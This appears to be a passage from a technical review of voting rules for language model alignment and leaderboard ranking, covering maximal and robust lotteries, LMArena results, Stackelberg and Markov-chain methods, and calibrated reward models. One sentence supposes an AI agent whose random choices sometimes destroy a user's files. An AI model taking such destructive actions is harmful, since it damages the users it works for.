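Evidence that the proportional rule works for language models is still limited. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on simulated preferences among ten colours. The proportional rule won 62% of comparisons against the original model, compared with 86% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Yet the proportional rule's α was only 0.09, so at least one colour got less than a tenth of its proportional share. They then ran two tests on one set of open-ended prompts, grouping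 preferences by expertise in the first and by style in the second. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, and the two methods' win rates differed by less than one point in each test. The proportional rule had the higher α, at 0.14 against 0.13 for expertise and 0.50 against 0.38 for style.

### Choosing among whole models

The alternatives can also be whole language models that a developer or customer wants to compare across many tasks. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. The evaluator then doesn't have to convert, say, seconds in one task and points in another to a common scale, and can give some tasks more weight than others.

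They favour maximal lotteries partly because of problems with Elo, a rating system from chess that uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. In one of their examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the data include ten copies of B, the Elo ratings predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time. A maximal lottery picks A with or without the extra copies of B.

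Leaderboards usually rank all the models. To get a ranking, Lanctot and colleagues compute a maximal lottery and put every model with a probability above zero in the top tier. They then remove those models and compute a new maximal lottery for the rest, repeating this until no models are left.

A model that wins overall can still serve some users badly. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users, English speakers and Spanish speakers. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3. Model 1 also beats model 3 among English speakers, but it loses to model 3 among Spanish speakers. The winner of every comparison gets 80% of the votes, a margin of 0.6.

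The groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. If English speakers make up a share w of all users, the overall margin of model 1 over model 3 is

0.6·w − 0.6·(1 − w) = 1.2·w − 0.6

With w = 0.49, model 1's margin over model 3 is −0.012, so model 3 narrowly beats model 1 and the three models form a cycle. The other two margins are 0.6, so the formula for three alternatives gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 0.6/1.212 = 0.495 each, and model 2 a probability of 0.010. With w = 0.51, model 1's margin over model 3 is +0.012, and model 1 wins for certain.

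This jump hardly matters for the population as a whole. If the true share is 0.51, the first lottery loses to model 1 by an average margin of only 0.012. But the jump matters a great deal to Spanish speakers, because 80% of them would prefer model 3 to getting model 1 for certain.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which protect against such shifts. A maximal lottery does as well as possible against its strongest rival under one margin matrix. Given a set of plausible matrices, a robust lottery has the highest possible average margin against its strongest rival under the least favourable matrix in the set.

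In the main version, each group has its own margin matrix, and the weight each group should get is uncertain. A number ρ between 0 and 1 limits how much weight can move between groups. With ρ = 0, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, all the weight could move to any one group, so the lottery has to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

| Lottery | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest win rate among English speakers | Lowest win rate among Spanish speakers |
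|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal, 49% English speakers | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 35% | 35% |
| Maximal, 51% English speakers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Robust, ρ = 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Each win rate is against the rival that does best in that group, and a model compared with itself counts as half a win. Compared with using model 1 for everyone, the robust lottery raises the win rate among Spanish speakers from 20% to 40% and lowers it among English speakers from 50% to 40%. It gives a third of the probability to model 2, although 80% of each group prefer model 1 to model 2. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3, which would otherwise be the strongest rival among Spanish speakers.

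A linear program finds the robust lottery. It maximises a number t, with a condition for each rival. If ρ is 1, the lottery's margin over that rival must be at least t in every group. If ρ is small compared with the groups' weights, the condition is

(average margin across groups) − ρ · (highest group margin − lowest group margin) ≥ t

The worst shift moves weight ρ from the group where the lottery does best against that rival to the group where it does worst. The full program handles every ρ by adding variables for each rival and group. Its size grows with the number of models times the number of groups, so it stays small for an ordinary leaderboard.

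Several properties of maximal lotteries survive in modified form:

- A robust lottery always exists.
- If one model beats every other under every matrix in the set, the robust lottery picks it for certain.
- If model x does better than model y against every rival under every matrix, y gets no probability.
- Adding copies of a model that are never better than the original leaves the probabilities of the other models unchanged.

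The robust rule is not population-consistent. Khalaf and colleagues describe two populations, each with its own set of plausible matrices, in which an even draw between options 2 and 3 is the best robust choice, with a guaranteed margin of −1/2. If the populations merge in equal shares, the even draw still guarantees only −1/2, but choosing option 2 with probability 1/3 and option 3 with probability 2/3 guarantees −1/3. Both populations share one worst case, which remains possible at full strength after the merger. The other worst cases become weaker, so the best lottery shifts to protect more against the shared one.

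Khalaf and colleagues reply that population-consistency is the wrong test for a rule based on worst cases. They also prove that in such mergers the best guarantee is at least the weighted average of the two separate ones. However, one reason for wanting the axiom was to stop whoever divides up the voters from influencing the result. With robust lotteries, whoever defines the groups has that influence. Dividing users by language may protect different people than dividing them by age, and with ρ = 1 a group with 1% of the users counts as much as one with 90%.

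### Results on leaderboards

Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on votes cast on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) from April to July 2025. They compared 23 models using 37,109 votes and grouped users by the language of their prompts. English had 26,172 votes, Polish 4,842, Russian 3,530 and Chinese 2,565. The maximal lottery picked Gemini 2.5 Pro with certainty. The robust lottery with ρ = 1 split the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

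Disagreement was measured as the chance that two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes on a pair of models, would prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs, it was 42% to 47%. These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because with only two models the measure can't go much above 50%, and it reflects which model each group's majority prefers, not how large that majority is.

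The figures are also based on few votes. The highest rate, 46.7%, comes from a comparison of Gemini 2.0 Flash with Opus 4, in which most English speakers preferred one model and most speakers of each of the other languages preferred the other. That comparison had 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If users of every language were evenly split on a pair, chance alone would put English on one side and the other three languages on the other about one time in eight. With 253 pairs, chance could easily explain the disagreement on some of the most disputed ones.

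The results on new votes are better evidence. The researchers computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the remaining 20%. As ρ increased, the win rate rose in the worst-served group and fell modestly in the best-served groups. On LMArena, the gap between training and test win rates fell from about 6% with a maximal lottery to about 2% with ρ = 1. A smaller gap makes the training win rate a better guide to performance on new votes, but it doesn't mean that overall performance is better. The researchers found a similar trade-off on HUMAINE, another leaderboard, where they grouped annotators by ethnicity.

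How much the best-served groups should give up is mostly a value judgement. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for ρ when the only uncertainty is sampling error in the groups' shares. With four groups and 37,109 votes, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.025 for 95% confidence. Choosing ρ = 1 goes far beyond correcting for sampling error and gives priority to whichever group the lottery serves worst. When the groups are languages, a developer can often avoid this trade-off by using a different model or lottery for each language, because the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to.

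## When is a random choice acceptable, and what could replace it?

In their 1992 study of maximal lotteries, Felsenthal and Machover asked whether society would accept an element of chance in its decisions. Most answers since then have been arguments rather than empirical evidence. In a primer on Condorcet voting, the Center for Effective Government notes that research also hasn't answered how much public acceptance depends on what the rule does when there is no Condorcet winner.

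### Chance in public decisions

In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* (2010), Rivest and Shen recommended maximal lotteries for practical use. They pointed out that officials already settle ties by chance. Two candidates for a council seat in Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards in 2009. A coin toss chose the mayor of Wendell, Idaho, later that year, and dice settled a council election in Sealy, Texas, in 2010.

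Rivest and Shen's view of a majority cycle as a generalised tie is only partly convincing, because whichever candidate the random draw selects from the cycle, a majority prefers another candidate. In an exact tie between two candidates, no majority prefers the loser.

The political scientist William Riker and the economist Roger Myerson raised the more basic objection that a result decided by a draw depends partly on chance, so it doesn't purely express what voters want. Rivest and Shen reply that this is backwards, because in a cycle voters would on average prefer some other rule's result to any fixed winner, whereas nothing beats the best lottery. They add that a fixed way of breaking the cycle, such as alphabetical order, is plainly unfair. Their reply shows that voters' preferences can determine the probabilities, but it doesn't remove the chance in the draw itself, which is what Riker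 and Myerson objected to.

Brandl and colleagues expect that many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of deliberative democracy, although the ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and regarded this as a mark of democracy. A small group that votes repeatedly on where to meet would probably mind much less. They think acceptance depends on how much randomness a rule involves and how risk-averse voters are. Risk aversion matters more when a decision is rarely repeated.

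Maximal lotteries use little randomness compared with random dictatorship, because they always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. But people may sometimes want more randomness. In an example from *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, voters and alternatives lie on a line, and the middle alternative wins every pairwise vote. Suppose 50 of 101 voters want left, 50 want right and one wants the middle. The other 100 find the middle only slightly better than the opposite side. A maximal lottery is certain to pick the middle, but those 100 voters would rather toss a coin between left and right.

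### One draw or many

Brandl and colleagues suggest using maximal lotteries where draws are frequent, such as on an internet radio station that picks each song from its listeners' stored preferences. The probabilities are the same in each draw, whatever was picked before, and the results even out over time.

A language model can work the same way if it makes a fresh draw for every response. In the example with 100 voters, the lottery picks a with probability 50%, b with 20% and c with 30%, and 35 of the voters rank b first, c second and a last. If b is worth 1 to these voters, c is worth 0.5 and a is worth 0, a draw is worth 0.35 to them on average. Over 100 responses, such a user's average will probably fall between 0.27 and 0.43. If the developer instead makes a single draw and gives everyone the same behaviour for the life of the model, these users have a 50% chance of always getting a,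 which is worth nothing to them.

The expected value is 0.35 in both cases, so someone who cares only about averages would be indifferent, but a risk-averse user wouldn't be. Developers choosing among whole models can often avoid a single random draw by sending a share of requests to each model.

Repeating a random choice increases the risk of harm when one bad result can do damage that good results elsewhere can't undo. If an AI agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per use of choosing an action that destroys a user's files, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 uses. A maximal lottery doesn't account for how bad an alternative is, so a developer would have to exclude such actions before computing the lottery.

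A lottery may even out across many users, but one person may get only a single draw. Two people who ask the same question about a benefit claim might get different advice and act on it. They had equal chances beforehand, but that may not satisfy the one who got the worse answer. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this randomness can be undesirable when consistency and reliability are critical.

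A system could draw once per user and remember the result, which would keep its answers to that person consistent. Results would then even out only across users, or across many different questions from the same user. If users can ask for another answer, the lottery has less influence over what they end up with. In the 100-voter example, someone who wants b would get it after five tries on average.

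### Always taking the likeliest answer

Rivest and Shen also propose a version for people who object to chance, which computes the maximal lottery and picks the candidate with the highest probability. They tested it in 10,000 simulated elections, each with five candidates and 100 voters placed at random on a sphere. Voters preferred candidates who were closer to them. About 64% of the elections had a Condorcet winner.

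| Opposing rule | Net share of voters who prefer the lottery's result | Net share who prefer the likeliest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Borda | 0.25% | 0.53% |
| Schulze | 0.01% | 0.14% |

The two versions were practically level against each other. The theory predicts this, because any alternative the lottery might draw ties with the lottery on average. The version without chance did slightly better against the other rules because none of them exploited its predictability. A rival given its choice in advance could beat it in every cycle. These results measure how often simulated voters prefer one outcome to another, not whether real voters accept either method.

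Always choosing the most likely answer can also produce one that faces more opposition than necessary. Suppose 40 voters rank a > b > c, 25 rank b > c > a, and 35 rank c > a > b. The maximal lottery gives c the highest probability, 50%, but 65 voters prefer b to c. Only 60 voters prefer another alternative to a.

Greedy decoding, in which a language model always produces its most likely next token, is even cruder. If a model begins 45% of its answers with "Yes", 30% with "No" and 25% with "Probably not", greedy decoding starts with "Yes", although 55% of the answers are negative.

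### How the alternatives treat a cycle

Several other methods avoid randomness or use it differently. The table shows their results for the original cycle among 100 voters, in which a beats b by 65 to 35, b beats c by 75 to 25, and c beats a by 60 to 40. The last column gives the largest average margin by which any fixed alternative beats the method's result.

| Method | a | b | c | Largest margin against it |
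|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0 |
| Minimax rule, or Stackelberg Leader without a KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.2, by c |
| Markov chain, with equal reference probabilities | 34% | 34% | 32% | 0.056, by b |
| Calibrated reward models, with one drawn per response | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.055, by a |

The minimax rule is a deterministic Condorcet rule that elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. The case for it is strongest once voters know the outcome. The largest majority that would prefer another alternative is 60 voters under minimax, but averages 65.5 after a draw from the maximal lottery. However, any deterministic rule that elects Condorcet winners violates population-consistency, and voters can sometimes get a better result by not voting.

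### Letting one player move first

Pásztor and colleagues reach a similar result by changing the order of play in NLHF. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits before the other moves. A Leader writes a response, then a Follower reads it and tries to write one that people prefer. The Leader learns to write responses that are hard to improve on.

Pásztor and colleagues give two main reasons for this order. The Follower has an easier task than a player in NLHF, because it improves a response it can see instead of guessing what a changing opponent will do. The Follower can also keep revising answers after training, which helps when a user's taste differs from the annotators' average.

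Randomising gains the Leader nothing, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying. Without KL penalties, the Leader can therefore always choose a fixed response y that maximises

the minimum over z of P(y,z)

where P(y,z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. This is the minimax rule. In the 100-voter cycle, the lowest shares are 40% for a, 35% for b and 25% for c, so the Leader picks a. The Follower answers a with c, c with b, and b with a, so repeated revisions go round the whole cycle.

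The Leader still elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it loses the protection against clones. Suppose we add an alternative d that 49 of the 100 voters rank first and 51 rank last. It loses to a, b and c by only 0.02 each, so the Leader picks d, which a maximal lottery would never do. If a, b and c are three versions of one answer, d wins only because there are three of them, since any single version would beat it by 51 to 49. Adding versions of a rival answer shouldn't get d elected, though someone could defend d as the choice with the smallest majority against it.

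Pásztor and colleagues tested language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that the Follower consistently beat models trained with RLHF and NLHF. It also improved answers from models it hadn't trained with. The Leader did about as well as the NLHF model, so the benefit seems to come from revising a first answer, which takes extra computation. With KL penalties, the Leader keeps some randomness too.

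*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses the same order of play, but to find comparisons that a preference model may get wrong.

### The Markov-chain approach

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that NLHF is too pessimistic. It prepares for the worst possible opponent, and they doubt that this is always the right aim when training a model that people use. They propose moving repeatedly from one response to another that people tend to prefer. From response x, the chance of moving to y is proportional to

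μ(y) · e^(U(x,y))

where μ is the reference policy and U(x,y) is larger when more people prefer y to x. After many moves, the probabilities settle at values that don't depend on the starting response, and these form the trained policy.

Suppose U(x,y) is the share of voters who prefer y to x, minus 1/2, and the reference probabilities are equal. In an even three-way cycle, the chain then gives each response a probability of 1/3, as a maximal lottery does. In the uneven 100-voter cycle, the chain's probabilities stay close to equal. Multiplying U by a larger number makes moves towards preferred responses more likely, but it doesn't in general lead to a maximal lottery.

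The chain can even give a Condorcet winner a very low probability. Suppose a, b and c beat one another in a cycle by 65 to 35, while d beats each of them by 51 to 49. With U multiplied by 50, the chain gives d a probability of about 0.1%, because it nearly always moves along the larger majorities round the cycle. NLHF with an equally weak KL penalty (τ = 0.02) gives d about 35%, rising towards 100% as the penalty shrinks.

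The welfare guarantee for maximal lotteries depends on the pessimism that Koriyama and Liang criticise. It holds because no rival beats a maximal lottery, including the response with the highest average utility. That proof does not apply to a method designed only for typical rivals.

Koriyama and Liang also argue that a chain suits users who keep asking for another answer better than the maximal lottery does. In an even cycle, a user of the lottery needs three answers on average to reach their favourite. With a chain that always moves to the response most preferred over the current one, they need only two. But they would also need two if the system picked answers at random without repeats, so the example shows the value of avoiding repeats more than of following majorities.

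Koriyama and Liang prove that their method and NLHF give nearly the same policy when a single score per response almost explains people's preferences. In a simulation with 20 responses, the two policies were nearly the same. The evidence so far is theoretical apart from small simulations, and they leave a practical implementation and a study of voting axioms to later work.

### Sets of reward models

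Developers can also preserve disagreement by training several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a weighted set of models in which the share preferring one response to another matches the share of people who do. Each reward model leads to its own policy with a coherent point of view. The method works without identifying annotators or dividing them into groups. The number of models needed for an average error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε.

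Three reward models, one for each ranking, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, together reproduce every majority in the 100-voter cycle, so no single model has to represent the cycle. If the system draws one model for each response, this is the same as random dictatorship. The system then loses the guarantee against rivals and is no longer certain to elect a Condorcet winner.

The set can also be ambiguous, because pairwise totals don't determine how many people rank each response first. When every pairwise vote is tied, two calibrated sets can fit the votes equally well even though one never produces b and the other produces it half the time.

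Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such a set. Drawing from it repeatedly preserves variety, which they consider especially valuable in creative work, where trained models tend to reuse a few high-scoring answers. The system can also show several answers together, write a consensus statement, or choose the policy that best matches a user's stated preference.

Showing all three answers in the cycle lets each user pick their favourite without a random draw, but gives them more to read. Matching the policy to the user avoids the extra reading, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Neither approach works when a group needs one shared decision, such as a single set of rules for a model that everyone must use.
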